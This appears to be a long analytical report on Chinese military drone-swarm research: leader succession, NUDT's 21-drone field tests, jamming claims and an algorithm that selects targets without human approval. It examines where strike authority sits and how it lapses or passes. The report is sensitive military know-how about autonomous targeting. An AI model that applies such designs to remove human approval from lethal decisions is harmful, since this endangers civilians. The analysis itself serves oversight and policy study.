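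The operator can name a backup leader before takeoff. *A Resilient and Energy-Efficient Smart Metering Infrastructure Utilizing a Self-Organizing UAV Swarm* (2025) describes this mechanism in a civilian design for reading utility meters, and is not evidence of Chinese military practice. The backup has all the leader's capabilities and stays on standby. It takes over at once if the leader crashes or loses contact, and if the leader predicts its own failure, it hands over before it fails. Prediction avoids the delay of detecting a failure, but it works only for failures that give warning, unlike a missile strike.

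The followers also have to change their offsets. In the example, drone 2 takes over at (950, 1950), heading north. If drones 3, 4 and 5 applied their old offsets to drone 2, the whole formation would shift about 71 meters back and to the left. If each subtracts drone 2's old offset from its own, none of them has to move. Drone 5's offset changes from 100 behind and 100 right to 50 behind and 150 right, which matches its current position.

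The remaining drones can elect a new leader. Each computes a score and shares it, and the drone with the highest score becomes leader. Researchers differ mostly over what the score should measure. The Air Force Engineering University review describes one mechanism that uses only motion data, and criticizes it for relying on a single source of information. *Resilient Formation Reconfiguration for Leader–Follower Multi-UAVs* combines motion data with other information through a belief rule base, a set of if-then rules that carry degrees of confidence. For example, a rule might rate a drone with a strong radio link and a half-full battery as a good leader with 70 percent confidence and an average one with 30 percent. In *Voting-Based Scheme for Leader Election in Lead-Follow UAV Swarm with Constrained Communication* (2022), Zuo and colleagues at the PLA Academy of Military Science let the drones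 vote. In another model, followers send signals of dissatisfaction that raise the leader's "shame value" until it triggers a new election, so a formation could replace a leader that is still flying but performing badly.

Drones must communicate to elect a new leader just when communication is least reliable. If jamming splits five drones into a group of three and a pair, each group may elect its own leader. Requiring a winner to get three of the original five votes prevents this, but leaves the pair without a leader.

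If the drones stored the route before takeoff, they can switch to a virtual leader, a computed point that moves along that route, as soon as the real leader goes silent. They do not need to vote on a new leader, but the stored route cannot include any changes the real leader made after its last report.

The formation can also split into groups, each following a different real or virtual leader. In *A review on fission-fusion behavior in unmanned aerial vehicle swarm systems*, from Beihang, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that these leaders can be designated or chosen by a simple election. The drawback is that each leader must be good at sensing, planning and communicating. Ding, Zhang and colleagues judge the method suitable for small swarms with an advanced control center, so it is a weak remedy for losing that center.

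### Tests of a failed leader

*Resilient Formation Reconfiguration for Leader–Follower Multi-UAVs* tests its method in simulation, using a network layout designed to limit changes. The rearranged formation kept 67 percent of its communication links when the leader left, 90 percent when a new drone joined, and 100 percent when a follower left.

Even a design meant to limit disruption had to replace about a third of its links after losing the leader. This figure does not measure how long the drones took to recover or how far they strayed from formation. According to the Air Force Engineering University review, the strategies are also inflexible when the task changes.

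A Chinese patent, *A Distributed Center Selection and Communication Method for UAV Swarm*, addresses a related problem, the loss of the drone at the center of a radio network. That drone is a communications hub and need not fly in front or steer the others. The validation, which appears from its wording to be a simulation, assumes six drones and shuts off the central one at random to imitate damage or loss. In one of the two cases, all six can exchange information normally beforehand, which makes it easier to elect a new center.

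Designs with several leaders are newer. The Air Force Engineering University review describes a 2025 method by Li and Dong that evaluates possible sets of leaders and picks the most flexible set that keeps the formation safe. The reviewers see problems with its communication load and scalability. They also find most earlier leader-election studies less suitable for large formations because those studies consider only one leader.

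Simulations can show that a succession rule works when the radio behaves as the programmer assumed, but they are weaker evidence for a formation under attack, which may lose its leader just as jamming prevents a vote. In 2017, Zong and colleagues concluded that real flight tests had achieved coordinated formations only in simple communication environments. The 2026 review still lists verification in real deployments among the field's practical challenges.

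### What the new leader inherits

In these designs, the duties that pass to a new leader concern flight and communication. In the simulated formation, the new leader takes the old leader's place in the network and guides the others. In the patent, the new center becomes the hub. The backup in the metering design takes over the most duties, including coordination, data collection and outside communication, but that system reads meters and does not carry out attacks.

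An analyst searching for "authority transfer" could easily mistake a paper on formation flight for evidence about weapons. *A Swift and Omnidirectional Formation Approach based on Hierarchical Reorganization* (2024), for example, describes "fluid leadership and authority redistribution" and a "power transition control algorithm". It deals with formation flight in cluttered surroundings, and "authority" here means influence over the other drones' positions.

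A formation can reassign tasks separately from choosing a new leader. The Air Force Engineering University review describes a method that, when a formation shrinks, uses minimum-cost matching to assign the remaining tasks to the remaining drones. If a launcher was on drone 1's task list, this method could give it to drone 4 while drone 2 became the new leader. Neither change would show which node, if any, had permission to approve an attack.

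A designer who did want a lead drone to hold targeting authority would have to make it share the target list regularly, so that its successor had a current copy. If the last copy went out 30 seconds before the crash, and the leader or a person removed a target 10 seconds before the crash, the successor would still have that target on its list. The designer would also have to specify who or what holds the permission to strike. The table shows what would happen to a permission that the old leader held.

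| Response to the loss | What the drones need beforehand | Who steers afterwards | What happens to the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset successor | A named backup and the route | The backup | It passes only if the backup holds the same permission |
| Election | A scoring rule and a working link | The winner | It passes if the designers tied it to the role, and lapses if they tied it to the old leader |
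| Virtual leader | The route and a common clock | No drone | It lapses, unless every drone has its own permission |
| Split into groups | Several possible leaders | One leader per group | Several drones may hold it at once |

None of these responses brings a person back into the targeting decision. A drone elected leader has a better battery or a stronger link than its neighbors, but neither makes it better at judging whether a vehicle is a legitimate target. If a crewed aircraft led the formation, its pilot could make that judgment.

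A split is the most dangerous outcome if permission to attack belongs to the role of leader. Suppose an officer allowed the leader to approve one attack, and jamming then divided the five drones into groups of three and two. If each group elected a leader, each could attack a different vehicle under the same permission. Requiring three votes to elect a leader would prevent the second attack, because the pair could not elect anyone. This rule takes only a line or two of software.

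## The 21-drone field experiment at NUDT

NUDT's formation with two leaders in every group of seven was one test of a complete swarm system, which Liu, Wang, Shen and colleagues described in December 2019 in *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms*. Three months earlier, *Coordinated flight control of miniature fixed-wing UAV swarms* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) had explained how the same drones hold formation. Together the papers make this the best-documented Chinese swarm design. They show that the software that assigns drones to targets runs on the drones themselves, whereas public accounts of Atlas do not show where it runs.

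The work had a military setting. In their paper, Wang and Shen thank a Ministry of Education fund for "equipment pre-research", the Chinese term for early work on military equipment. The drones flew one formation called "Ba-Yi", or "eight-one", after 1 August, the PLA's founding day. Shen had also co-written a 2009 article on how people can supervise several drones. A journal accepted the formation paper in March 2019, so the flights are more than seven years old, and NUDT's current swarms may work differently.

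### Five layers

Liu and colleagues divide the system into five layers.

| Layer | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level control | A small real-time processor on each drone | Holds speed, height and attitude |
| High-level control | A more powerful Linux computer on each drone | Recognizes targets, plans routes, guides the drone |
| Coordination | The same Linux computer | Forms groups and divides tasks among drones |
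| Communication | Radios on the drones and on the ground | Carries commands, positions, images and video |
| Human interaction | The ground station | Shows the situation and sends commands |

Each drone carries two processors, one of which runs only the flight control software, so that image recognition cannot delay the attitude corrections that keep the aircraft stable. At its cruising speed of 19 meters per second, a drone travels nearly 4 meters during a delay of 0.2 seconds.

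This processor turns a desired heading into a bank angle. A banked aircraft changes heading at a rate of g · tan φ / V, where g is gravitational acceleration, φ is the bank angle and V is the airspeed. At 19 meters per second and 30 degrees of bank, the drone turns about 17 degrees a second. A drone that climbs without extra thrust slows down, so one controller manages speed and height together by setting both the pitch and the throttle.

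A further step, control allocation, translates an order such as "roll right" into movements of whatever control surfaces the aircraft has, so the same software can fly different aircraft. The team put the computers, autopilot and radios into a 450-gram box about 11 centimeters on each side, and flew it on fixed-wing and tilt-rotor drones with 1.8-meter wingspans.

### One mission, from the ground to the aircraft

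For example, suppose an operator wants six drones to find and follow two trucks moving somewhere inside a one-kilometer square.

Liu and colleagues rejected ordinary ground-control software, in which a person supervises the flight of each aircraft, because a swarm would overwhelm its operator. Their main panel is meant to offer commands to search for targets, track them or take up a formation. For a command such as "track targets", the operator supplies the area. The operator can also string commands into a sequence, and the ground station sends each one only after it receives an acknowledgment of the one before.

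On each drone, a program called the "commander" receives the command. It has no authority over other drones. It checks that the drone's other software is working, keeps track of the drone's current mode, and allows or forbids actions according to that mode and the mission. It also sorts incoming commands, sending tracking missions to the planning software and changes of settings to storage.

The coordination layer then groups the drones according to the mission and which drones can reach one another by radio. If a ridge separated the six drones into two sets of three, each set could become its own group. Grouping also limits how many other drones each one has to track. If every drone in the 21-drone field test had tracked all the others, the swarm would have needed 420 records (21 × 20). Three groups of seven need only 126 (3 × 7 × 6), plus some exchange between groups.

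Next, the software splits the mission into tasks according to a configuration that people set beforehand, and the drones divide the tasks among themselves. Liu and colleagues mention auctions and mathematical optimization as suitable methods, but do not say which one they used in the flight. In an auction, drones 1, 2 and 3 might win the northern truck and the others the southern one. If drones 3 and 4 claimed the same place, a conflict resolver would trigger a new allocation.

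Each drone now plans its own part of the mission. Because the mission gives an area and not the trucks' exact positions, the planner first produces a route that covers the area, using the status of neighboring drones to avoid collisions. The guidance software converts the route into a desired heading, speed and height, which the low-level processor carries out. When the drone's camera software recognizes a truck, guidance switches from following the route to circling the truck.

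The companion paper adds another way for a mission to begin. In its onboard software, an "orientation" module assesses what the cameras have found, interprets the target's intentions and looks for threats. If the situation violates conditions that people set in advance, the module starts the mission planner by itself. Wang and colleagues give no example of such a condition and report no test of the module. Depending on the conditions, it might just reroute a drone around a threat, or it might start the pursuit of an object that no operator had mentioned.

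### What "fully distributed" covers

Liu and colleagues call this architecture "fully distributed", meaning that the swarm needs no central controller to coordinate a mission. Each drone observes, decides and acts for itself and negotiates with the others. The researchers contrast this with systems that plan missions on the ground, such as Telekyb, a framework for controlling several quadrotors.

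The description fits the division of work among the drones, but the swarm still has a central commander. According to Wang and colleagues, one person in a converted ground vehicle plots trajectories, monitors the flight and sends high-level commands. People also set the target area and write the configuration that breaks a mission into tasks. Even if the ground vehicle provided no further input after takeoff, the drones would still be carrying out a mission that someone on the ground had chosen.

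Formation flight is less distributed than task allocation, since most of the drones hold positions relative to a leader. Each leader follows its own route and compares its remaining distance to the next waypoint with that of neighboring leaders, so that they all arrive together. A leader with 300 meters to go has to fly a little faster than a neighbor with 260. If a leader has strayed far from its route, it ignores the others until it is back on course.

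A leader in this design directs its followers only by giving them a position to steer by. The task allocator decides which drones track which target, and which drones lead or follow. Any drone can lead or follow, and the onboard program contains the control rules for both roles. In Scharre's hierarchical model, by contrast, leaders divide tasks among their followers.

After takeoff, the drones circle at several altitudes while they wait for the rest, and the groups at different heights try to line up. Each group computes the average angle of its members around the circle and exchanges it with the other groups. If one group averages 40 degrees and another 60, the first speeds up and the second slows down. Wang and colleagues found that this method, in which no group leads, fails when the drones are spread evenly around the circle, so they begin by picking one group as the leader and having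 the others align with it.

Wang and colleagues call the same five-layer architecture "hierarchical", but the hierarchy is one of software layers and not of drones.

### Three radio channels

The designers faced a tradeoff between range and capacity. Wi-Fi-type links carry a lot of data, but Liu and colleagues note that most published systems used them over distances on the order of 300 meters. Radio modems reach more than 10 kilometers but carry only about 100 kilobits per second. The team therefore gave the swarm three separate channels.

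The first carries commands, positions and coordination messages, which have to arrive quickly. The team shortened the messages of MAVLink, a common drone protocol, to fit the radio's capacity. If each drone sent a 40-byte position report ten times a second over one shared channel, 21 drones would need about 67 kilobits per second. A swarm of 96 would need about 307, three times what the radio can carry. In the NUDT network, each drone communicates directly with at most its eight nearest neighbors, so the load on each drone doesn't grow with the swarm.

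The second channel carries images and video, which can tolerate delay. Even a video stream of one megabit per second would need ten times the capacity of the command channel, so the operator depends on the second channel to see a target. If it fails while the command channel keeps working, the operator can still send orders and receive the drones' positions but can't see what they have found. In an armed swarm, the operator could approve a strike without being able to check the target.

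The third is a manual channel for flying an individual drone by remote control. The swarm does not use it for autonomous flight. Liu and colleagues gave every drone this link to protect the aircraft in an accident. In an armed version, it could also be a last way to call off one drone, but stopping a whole swarm this way would be slow because a pilot can fly only one drone at a time by hand. The team does not report how many pilots stood by during the tests.

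The ground station came in three forms. The main one was a vehicle with its own servers. A portable station with several screens was meant for places a car could not easily reach, such as mountains and lakes, and a tablet let drone pilots or "high authorities" monitor the swarm. Liu and colleagues recommend that the station analyze incoming data before showing it and highlight the results of interest, so the operator would first look at what the software had selected.

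### What the flights showed

The team flew the drones over an area of five square kilometers. In the largest test, 21 fixed-wing drones flew in three groups, each with two leaders and five followers, and the groups kept 160 meters apart along the route. The drones switched among several patterns, including a triangle, a V, two rows and two columns.

Liu and colleagues repeated the formation flight with 3, 7, 10, 14 and 21 drones and measured how far each drone was from its intended position, averaged over all the drones and the whole flight. The average stayed around 10 meters at every size, which suggests that the formation control can scale from 3 to 21 drones without losing accuracy. The grouping helps explain this, since a follower in a swarm of 21 has the same job as a follower in a swarm of seven.

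Wang and colleagues give no maximum error for the whole swarm, and an average can hide a large error by a single drone. If 20 drones were each 5 meters out of place and one were 110 meters out of place, the average would still be 10 meters. They do report limits for the six leaders in the 21-drone flight. Once the leaders had settled into formation, they stayed within 10 meters of their routes and within about 11 degrees of the right heading. The coordination error among the leaders was large at first and then shrank toward zero, as did the errors of the five followers the team examined.

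Ten meters is more than five wingspans, which is good enough for searching an area but poor for flying close together. The drones therefore needed a separate program to avoid collisions. It predicted the next positions of a drone and its neighbors and changed speed or heading if they came too close. The onboard computer made this decision within 50 milliseconds, and the drones completed the maneuver and returned to formation within 10 seconds, the time it takes to fly 180 to 190 meters at their cruising speed of 18 to 19 meters per second. The drones also flew around balloons and quadrotors that the team put in their path.

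The target test used only three drones. They searched with cameras, recognized a target and combined their observations to estimate its position and path. They then circled it at a radius of 100 meters, spaced 120 degrees apart. At 19 meters per second, one lap takes about 33 seconds, so a drone passes any given bearing about every 11 seconds. When a building blocked one drone's view, the others could still see the target.

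Combining views also improves the position estimate. If a drone flies 100 meters above the ground and 100 meters to one side of a truck, and its camera points 2 degrees too high, it will place the truck about 7 meters too far away. A drone with the same fault on another side of the circle errs in a different direction, so the average of the three positions can be closer to the truth than any single one.

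The recognition result is harder to judge, because Liu and colleagues don't report the success rate or the number of false alarms or attempts. They say their work is the first to demonstrate formation flight, target recognition and tracking within one architecture for fixed-wing swarms in the field. The claim holds for the architecture, but no test had 21 drones looking for targets. With three drones and one target, the task allocator also had little to do, since all the drones tracked the same object.

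The drones took off one after another, each after taxiing about 20 meters, and all 21 were in the air 110 seconds after the launch command. The mean was 5.25 seconds per drone, compared with 33.5 seconds in an earlier American experiment with up to 50 fixed-wing drones. Faster launches leave more useful flight time. At 33.5 seconds each, launching 50 drones takes 28 minutes, nearly half of the NUDT drones' nominal one-hour endurance. At NUDT's rate, it would take less than four and a half minutes.

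Landing was slower, at a mean of 21.7 seconds per drone, which works out to about seven and a half minutes for all 21. The whole flight lasted 21 minutes, so the full swarm was in the air together for only about 11 or 12 minutes.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that theirs may be the first flight, at least in China, of more than 20 fixed-wing drones in formation under distributed coordination algorithms. They write that in most earlier studies, each drone followed a route from the ground station without sharing information with the others. They do not mention CETC's earlier flights of 67 and 119 drones, either because they did not count those flights as distributed coordination or because they were comparing only published research.

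### Where an attack would fit

Although the NUDT drones carried no weapons and neither paper includes a step for approving a strike, the design covers most of the steps that come before a strike.

| Step | Who does it in the NUDT design | What the team tested |
|---|---|---|
| Set the mission and area | The operator | Commands to the swarm from the ground |
| Define the target type | Not stated | One target for the recognition software |
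| Detect an object | Each drone's camera software | Three drones |
| Identify it | Recognition software on the drone | Three drones, with no success rate |
| Assign a drone to it | The drones, through the task allocator | Three drones on one target |
| Approve a strike | No such step | Nothing |
| Steer onto the target | No such step; the drones circle | Circling at 100 meters |
| Call off the mission | Not described; a pilot could take over one drone | Nothing |

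A drone that can recognize a vehicle, agree with other drones on which one follows it and keep it in view already has many of the functions of a loitering munition. The papers do not show that NUDT built the remaining functions. Liu and colleagues list search and rescue, forest fire control and cooperative surveillance or mapping as possible extensions. Their design would make other extensions easy too, since developers can add a new planner to the existing ones for routes, formations and tracking as long as it uses the same interface.

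If engineers added an attack planner, the "commander" program would be a natural place to control it, because that program already allows or forbids actions. It could block an attack order unless the operator had sent a message approving that particular target, or it could just as easily allow attacks on any target of a given type inside the mission area. Engineers could then switch from human approval to delegation by changing that program's rules, without changing the radios, drones or task allocation.

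The design would also let people at the ground station keep the power of approval while the drones did everything else. For example, three drones could circle a truck and send video over the second channel while the operator decided whether to approve. The operator would need both a picture of the target and a working command link, and the team tested neither under interference in these flights.

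### The team's later papers

A series of narrower studies built on the 2019 system. In their April 2020 review, Wang and colleagues compared swarm projects in China and abroad and treated building a distributed command system as one of four themes.

Collision avoidance was one of the first parts to get its own architecture. In *A Hierarchical Collision Avoidance Architecture for Multiple Fixed-Wing UAVs*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, "hierarchical" again describes the software, which combines three methods for different stages of a conflict. One plans a new path during flight, another has the drones predict and adjust their movements together, and the last is a quick geometric reaction.

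More recent work concentrates on affine formations, in which each follower computes its position from several leaders. Chen Hao, who co-authored the 2019 formation paper and is now an associate professor at NUDT, has worked on these formations with Wang Xiangke, including in *Distributed Framework Construction for Affine Formation Control* (2025).

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical control method for affine formation of fixed-wing UAV swarm*, divide the swarm into a layer of leaders and a layer of followers. The leaders follow a preset path together and create the shape of the formation, while the followers only have to keep their places in it. The researchers report that their method avoids obstacles more successfully and corrects the followers' errors faster than existing algorithms. They tested it by having flight software control six simulated drones, and they released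 the code publicly.

This line of research has improved how the drones fly together, but it has kept the leader-follower structure of 2019, and none of these papers addresses who may order a strike. A 2025 simulation with six drones is weaker evidence about a working swarm than the 21-drone flights, although it may be a better test of the new control law because researchers can repeat the same dangerous situation many times in simulation.

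### A lost leader or a broken ground link

Wang and colleagues state that their formation control is reasonably robust to random delays, lost messages and drone failures. They argue from control theory that the formation stays stable if delays stay within a limit, though longer delays make it fly less accurately. They leave the detailed analysis of the followers' algorithm to later work. Neither paper reports a flight in which the team switched off a leader.

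The design has some of the parts needed to recover from losing drones. When a crash or failure reduces their number, the system is supposed to choose a new formation pattern and give each follower a place in it. It picks the arrangement that minimizes the longest distance any drone has to move. For example, it would move two followers 40 meters each rather than move one 10 meters and the other 60, even though the total movement is greater.

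Every drone can fly as a leader or a follower, and each group has two leaders, which gives some redundancy. However, the papers do not describe how the drones would detect the loss of a leader or choose a replacement. The task allocator might run again to choose one, since it assigns the leaders. The new leader would gain no authority over targets, because leaders in this design have none.

Liu and colleagues mention "failsafe policies" for the ground link only once, when describing the operator's command sequence. If the ground station detects an error after sending a command, it triggers these policies instead of sending the next command. Liu and colleagues do not say what the policies make the drones do. Because the ground station has to trigger them, the policies are also of little use when jamming has cut it off, unless the drones have a matching rule of their own.

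Suppose the operator has prepared three commands, to form up, search an area and then track what the drones find, and the link fails during the search. The drones have the search order but not the tracking order, which is still at the ground station. It is unclear from the 2019 papers what the drones would do next. The team ran its test under jamming in 2026.

The order of the commands would matter more if the swarm were armed. If the link failed between separate "track" and "attack" commands, the drones would not have permission to strike, whereas a single command covering both would have given it in advance. Liu and colleagues let operators assemble commands in any sequence, so in an armed version the person who wrote the sequence would decide how much authority the drones kept.

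## The 2026 jamming test and the loss of the ground link

On 20 January 2026, a CCTV defense program showed an NUDT swarm that its developers say can keep working under jamming. The date comes from Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) in *PLA Watch*, a newsletter of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. The broadcast bears on what the drones do when they lose contact with the ground station, which NUDT's 2019 papers left open. An NUDT researcher claimed that jammed drones can plan their own paths and search an area. Some press coverage made stronger claims.

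### What the researcher, the broadcaster and the press claimed

The researcher was Xiang Xiaojia, a research fellow at NUDT's School of Intelligent Science. The fullest English account is a syndicated story on the Indian news site NDTV, which draws on the South China Morning Post. It quotes Xiang as telling CCTV that each drone carries an intelligent algorithm and that the drones form a swarm through "interconnection and autonomous negotiation". It reports the anti-jamming claim only indirectly, saying that the team had tested an autonomous anti-jamming algorithm under electromagnetic interference and that drones carrying it could still plan flight paths and conduct "swarm coverage searches", in which a swarm searches a whole area.

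The trade site DroneXL, which lists NDTV as its source, printed almost the same sentence in quotation marks, as if these were Xiang's exact words. The words had already been translated and then summarized by at least one newsroom, so small differences in wording matter little. In every version, Xiang's claim about jammed drones covers only searching.

According to NDTV's account of the CCTV narration, the drones divide tasks by algorithm and can scout and attack several targets at once. Some scout, some jam or act as decoys, and others attack, and each drone can switch between these roles. The narration presents these as general abilities of the swarm and does not describe the strikes in connection with jamming.

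The narrator also said that "a single person" can control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched together from several vehicles. At 48 drones per Swarm-1 vehicle, that would take at least five vehicles. NDTV reported that the footage showed researchers watching the live status of "multiple drones" on a screen, so the figure of 200 is a claimed capacity. DroneXL nevertheless wrote that the footage showed one operator directing 200 drones, and Tom's Hardware described a single soldier controlling them.

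The Tom's Hardware headline also says that the drones cooperate even after losing communication with their operator. Xiang's reported claim is only about drones that are "interfered with", which could mean a lost ground link, noise on the links between drones, or bad satellite positions. DroneXL added that the drones redistribute tasks after losses, a claim NDTV does not attribute to Xiang or CCTV. DroneXL also warns that the test almost certainly took place in a controlled setting, with coordinates mapped beforehand and clear skies.

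### The same claim in 2023

NDTV and Morris and colleagues give a date for the broadcast but not for the flights, so the jamming test may have taken place before 2026. In August 2023, Global Times' *PLA unveils 'self-repairing' drone swarm, interactive AR tech* reported on an official documentary for the PLA's 96th anniversary, probably *Chasing Dreams*, an eight-part CCTV series that Semafor describes as part of a propaganda effort around Taiwan. Xiang also appeared in the documentary and made much the same points about algorithms on each drone and resistance to jamming. The team had trained the drones with millions of simulations and hundreds of real flights.

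The 2023 report describes an undated test in more detail than any account of the 2026 broadcast. Dozens of drones lost their communication and navigation links with the ground control station one by one. They restored the links using anti-jamming algorithms on other drones in the swarm. The swarm then planned its path, searched a wide area and guided loitering munitions to destroy the target.

Of the state-media accounts, this one comes closest to describing a jammed swarm that attacks on its own, but it does not rule out a human role in the decision. Global Times refers to "the target", so people may have chosen it before the flight, as they did in the Atlas demonstration. The drones had also restored their links before the search and the strike. If those included the link to the ground, an operator could have looked at the target and approved the attack. Global Times does not mention who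 approved it.

*US-China competition to field military drone swarms could fuel global arms race*, a later news story carried by the investment site Value the Markets, describes the drones regrouping and switching to self-guidance after jamming cut their communications. The drones sound more independent here than in Global Times, where they recover their links first. Both outlets summarized the same film without seeing the software.

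The drones in the 2023 film were medium-sized and of several types, including one that takes off vertically. They don't seem to be a single family launched from a Swarm-1's tubes, so the 200-drone figure and the jamming test may come from different aircraft on different days. If CCTV was reusing the earlier test, the evidence for jamming resistance comes from a flight of dozens of drones.

### Which signal is jammed

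"Interference" can refer to the loss of different radio links. A jammer can break the ground link but leave the drones in contact with one another, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance and the drones can be closer to each other than to the ground station.

If a ground station is 20 kilometers behind a drone and a jammer of equal power is 5 kilometers ahead, the jammer is four times closer, so its signal at the drone is 4², or 16, times stronger than the operator's. A neighboring drone 200 meters away transmits at one hundredth of the jammer's power but is 25 times closer, so its signal is 25² / 100, or about 6, times stronger than the jammer's. The drones can therefore still communicate with one another.

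In this example, the links among the drones also fail once the jammer is within 2 kilometers. At 1 kilometer, the jammer's signal is four times as strong as a neighboring drone's. Directional antennas and frequency hopping change these distances in practice, but the ground link still tends to fail first.

Jamming acts on receivers, so a ground link can also fail in only one direction. If a ridge shields the ground station from the jammer, the drones' video may still reach the operator while the operator's orders no longer reach the drones. The operator of an armed swarm could then watch a strike but be unable to stop it.

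Drones can sometimes rebuild the ground link by passing messages back through drones farther from the jammer. With the figures above, and assuming the jammer, swarm and station are in a straight line, this would take a chain of about ten low-power relay drones, because hops close to the jammer have to be short. If the drones lose contact one by one, as in the 2023 test, those still linked to the station can relay for the rest.

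A drone that loses only satellite navigation keeps its communication links and still receives orders, but it has to estimate its position from its speed and heading. At 19 meters per second, a heading error of 1 degree puts the estimate about 200 meters off after ten minutes. If a commander has permitted attacks only within a certain area, that limit becomes less reliable, because the drone could attack something outside the boundary while its software records a strike inside it.

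The Chinese review *Interference management for UAV swarms* (Zhao and Tong, 2025) treats jammed links and lost positioning as separate problems. It lists Wi-Fi interference and positioning failure as the main problems for the smallest drones, and jamming of the satellite link for large, long-endurance ones. Most of the remedies it lists are ways to maintain a link, such as frequency hopping, switching to another link, and relaying.

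Xiang's coverage search probably needs the links among the drones. Suppose ten drones search five square kilometers at 19 meters per second, each with a camera that sees a strip 200 meters wide. If they divide the area perfectly, they cover it in a little over two minutes. If they can't exchange messages and each flies at random, the share they cover is 1 − e^(−c), where c is the total area their cameras sweep divided by the search area. After the same time, c is 1 and they have covered 63 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes three times as long.

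The drones could instead each store an assigned strip of the area before takeoff. This requires no messages, but if a drone crashes, its strip goes unsearched. Xiang credits the swarm's abilities to "interconnection" and "negotiation", so the claim seems to assume that at least some drones can still receive one another's messages.

### What a drone can do when the ground falls silent

Designers have to decide before takeoff what a drone will do if it stops receiving signals from the ground. The table lists the main options.

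| Behavior | What the drone has to store | What happens to targeting authority |
|---|---|---|
| Return | A route home | It lapses for this flight |
| Loiter (circle and wait) | A waiting area and a time limit | The operator keeps it but cannot use it until the link returns |
| Go on searching | The search area | As for loitering, while the drones collect possible targets |
| Complete an assigned strike | The approved target | The operator has already used it, but can no longer cancel the strike |
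| Choose a new target | A target type and the limits on attacking it | The drones use it under a delegation |

Returning is the most cautious rule, but it lets an opponent defeat the whole swarm with a jammer and can lead the opponent to the launch vehicles. Loitering uses up flight time. A drone with an hour's endurance uses a third of it by waiting 20 minutes for the link.

Xiang claims that the drones continue searching while the link is down, which keeps the swarm useful without giving them any power to attack. When the link comes back, the operator receives a list of finds, some of them out of date. A truck moving at 10 meters per second could be 6 kilometers away ten minutes after a drone saw it.

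Whether a drone is completing a strike or choosing a new target depends on whether the target moves. If an officer has approved an attack on a bridge, the drone needs only the coordinates. If the officer approved an attack on one truck in a convoy, the drone has to find that truck again. If it picks a similar truck instead, software has chosen the target, although the record will show an approved strike.

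A Ukrainian operation falls between the two. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes how operators piloted drones toward long-range bombers at Russian airbases. If the signal lagged or failed, software trained on images of the bombers took over, and the drone struck when its camera picture matched its stored target. People had already chosen the airbases and the type of aircraft. Ukraine's security service claims that 41 aircraft were hit, while conservative counts put the number destroyed at a dozen or more. Matching a bomber parked on a military airfield is an unusually easy task to delegate to software, because few civilian objects there look like one.

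Designers can also combine the rules, so that the scouts could go on searching while the armed drones circle. The role switching that CCTV describes would complicate this, because an armed drone might be a scout when the link fails and an attacker a minute later. The rule would have to apply to the drone's current role. Neither Xiang nor the narration, as NDTV reports them, explains which rule the armed drones follow.

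### Chinese studies of swarms with broken links

HG-STR, a recent Chinese algorithm from a team under Zhang Dong, an associate professor at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, also chooses targets. Chen (2026) reported on it in the South China Morning Post article *Chinese scientists create self-deciding algorithm for drone swarm*. World Journal's *中無人機精進「團滅」敵方 6.6毫秒決策、殺傷率100%* gives a fuller summary, relaying the Post's story by way of a Chinese news site.

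The algorithm represents the battlefield as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. The points are friendly drones, search areas and enemy targets, and the software treats the relation between two points differently depending on their kinds. For instance, it treats a nearby enemy as a high-priority threat and a nearby friendly drone as a chance to cooperate.

Each drone also has a memory of the last known positions of its teammates and of enemy targets, so it can keep operating when messages stop. The memory goes out of date quickly. An enemy truck moving at 10 meters per second could be anywhere in a circle of about 0.3 square kilometers after 30 seconds, and in a circle four times as large after a minute.

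A drone then decides, in order, whether to search or strike, which target to attack, and how many munitions to use. With 50 targets and up to four munitions each, a single combined choice would have 201 options (200 attacks, or continuing to search). Splitting it into three steps leaves only 56 options to score (2 + 50 + 4). A decision takes about 6.6 milliseconds, during which a drone flying at 19 meters per second moves 13 centimeters. Nobody could review each decision at that speed, so a person could approve strikes only if the designers made the drone stop and wait.

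The tests were simulations. The team reports a 96 percent mission success rate and a 100 percent kill rate, and the success rate was still 94 percent when it tightly limited the drones' communication range. World Journal does not define the two rates, but since they differ, success presumably requires something more than destroying every target, such as finishing before time or fuel runs out. DroneXL (2026) doubted in June that the algorithm would perform this well under real fire and with broken sensors. Zhang's team says it still has to work on delayed messages and corrupted data.

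In World Journal's account, no person approves a strike at any stage, and the graph has no category for civilians. An unnamed Chinese defense expert suggested that commanders might have such drones, when cut off from people, act on one last order to find and destroy every enemy. That would be a very broad delegation, but it is the expert's prediction, and the researchers did not report such a feature. The expert also said that most drone missions still depend on human remote control.

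Other studies cover replanning when links or drones fail, but not attack. In *复杂动态环境下多无人机韧性协同任务规划算法* (roughly, "resilient task planning for several drones in complex, changing conditions"), Zhao, Xie and Wang assign tasks and plan routes together. Their planner weighs each task's value against energy use, radio link quality and a penalty for interference. For example, a task worth 10 points that loses 3 for its route and 4 for interference scores 3. A task worth 8 that loses 4 for its route and none for interference scores 4, so the drone takes the second task.

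The planner also removes deadlocks, in which two drones each wait for the other to finish first. When a drone fails or an urgent task arrives, software trained by trial and reward replans during the flight. The team simulated fixed tasks, larger problems, changing events and interruptions, and reports better completion rates and faster recovery than with the algorithms it used for comparison. The model factors listed in the abstract do not include human approval. The team may not have had weapons in mind, since all three researchers belong to a center for postal-industry technology. However, the planner would represent either a parcel delivery or an attack on a radar as a value with a deadline.

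*Software-defined resilient networking architecture for UAV swarms* (Gan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), published in NUDT's own journal, uses "control authority" in a different sense. The paper is about rebuilding a swarm's network after jamming or physical attack. When a node fails, control authority moves to another under a mixture of centralized and distributed control. This is authority over the network, since the controller in a software-defined network decides how messages travel. Repairing the network could even strengthen human control, if the new controller found a route back to the ground station and the operator could again refuse a strike.

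Researchers still treat weak links as an unsolved problem. *Key Technologies for Loitering Munition Swarm Systems* (Zou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists weak connectivity, limited onboard computing and complex battlefields as the combat conditions that the swarms' AI-based technologies must handle, and discusses the remaining challenges. The review was published on 30 July, two months after the reports on HG-STR.

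## Consensus control: swarms without a fixed leader

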